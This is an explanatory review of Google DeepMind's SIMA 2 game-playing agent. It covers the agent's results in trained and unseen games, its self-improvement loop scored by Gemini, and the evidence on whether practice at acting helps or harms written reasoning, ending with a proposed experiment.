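*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent trained to act in many virtual worlds. The agent is a version of Gemini with further training on video games. It sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a person would, and follows instructions in words or pictures. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then from its own attempts at tasks whose results a program could check.

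In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. The team also tested it on two games it hadn't trained on. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. In *ASKA*, a game about a Viking village, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

These games are hard for human beginners too. People who had played other games, but not these two, succeeded on their first attempts at about 19 per cent of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the *ASKA* tasks. But they learned so quickly that after two or three tasks, the researchers no longer counted them as beginners. Comparing first attempts therefore leaves out fast learning, which people are especially good at.

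SIMA 2 can also improve by practising in a new game. In *ASKA*, one copy of Gemini suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored the attempts from video. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's scores rose with each round of training until they passed the success threshold across the whole set. It needed no further human demonstrations, but its scores depended on Gemini's judgement, which the team had adjusted to match human preferences on a small set of examples.

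The team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that turns a description or a picture into a realistic-looking world that a user can move through. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could find its way to particular places in cities and natural landscapes. The team didn't report a success rate. They consider this a first sign that such training could eventually transfer to physical robots, but navigating these worlds doesn't require balance or a sense of touch.

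Hafner and colleagues say that Genie 3 also offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and that models of its kind still don't reliably reproduce the exact physics of objects. An agent can learn to find the kitchen in such a world, but not how hard to grip a glass.

### Whether skills transfer in both directions

If general intelligence could develop only through a body, practice at acting in a physical or simulated world should also help a system with nonphysical tasks. Most of the evidence so far is instead about whether learning from text and images helps a system act.

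Hafner and colleagues trained several systems to imitate the same recordings of *Minecraft*. One started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on a great deal of text and many images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of the tests and did much better than a system trained from scratch. Gemma 3 had also had far more training in total, so its advantage may not all have come from knowing about the world. A system that started from Dreamer 4's video predictions did better still, even before it practised. For this game, learning to predict the game itself was more useful than learning from a broad range of text and images.

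SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, whose general knowledge helps it understand what people want. Its game training used only English instructions, but it can also follow instructions in French or Mandarin. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it works out that this means the red one, though it didn't learn the colour of tomatoes from the games. SIMA 1 couldn't have done this, but SIMA 2 also had more kinds of training, so its higher success rates can't all be due to Gemini.

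But general knowledge is not enough for acting. Without training on games, a small version of Gemini completed only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the training games, and a larger one 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked on the instructions for how to reply. The team concludes that skill at acting doesn't simply emerge from current training on language and images. That training presumably covered a lot about axes and trees, but not which mouse movements would use an axe on a tree. V-JEPA 2 also needed some robot data before it could use what it had learned from video. In both cases, fairly specific practice made much broader knowledge usable.

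The SIMA Team also measured transfer in the other direction, by giving three written tests to SIMA 2 and to the same model without the game training. SIMA 2 scored 8.4 per cent lower in programming, 15.4 per cent lower in competition mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower in science. These are percentages of the original model's score, so a score of 60 on the science test would fall to about 48.

The team calls this a minor regression and concludes that skill at acting "need not come at the expense of general intelligence". A fall of nearly a fifth in science doesn't seem minor, though SIMA 2 kept most of its abilities and did better than some other systems. The team cites work in which training a model only on actions destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. The SIMA 2 team avoided this by mixing ordinary training data with the game data.

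The fall in scores isn't good evidence that acting is bad for reasoning either. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn something very different, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training the same model on thousands of hours of birdsong might have lowered its science score just as much. To separate the effect of acting from that of any unfamiliar material, the team would have needed to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of extra training on something else.

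It is also hard to tell from the two stages of training whether acting helps with reasoning. After SIMA 2 had learned from recordings, its mathematics score was down by 25.5 per cent. After it had also learned from its own attempts, the fall had shrunk to 15.4 per cent, but its programming and science scores got worse over the same stage. The mathematics exam has only 15 questions in each paper, so a few lucky answers could make a noticeable difference.

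Mathematics and science exams may be the wrong place to look for a benefit. Moving around a world might help a system to plan, as Goertzel suggested, or to notice when a plan is failing or reason about causes. Most of the games are also about gathering things, building and fighting, and a more varied world might teach more. These replies are reasonable, but they would have to be tested. *Embodied AI Agents*, a paper by researchers at Meta, says that bodies already help AI systems act in the world and gain people's trust, but it lists more human-like learning only as a promising area to explore.

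A good experiment would use at least three copies of one model, each trained further with the same amount of computing power. The first would act in a simulated world, the second would watch recordings of the first, and the third would read more text. All three would keep practising their old skills to limit forgetting. Researchers could then ask each one to organise a conference, find the mistake in a legal argument and learn the rules of an invented language. If the first copy did clearly better than the other two, that would be strong evidence that acting helps with thinking. If the second did as well as the first, the benefit would come from what the simulated world contains, and the model wouldn't have needed to act in it.
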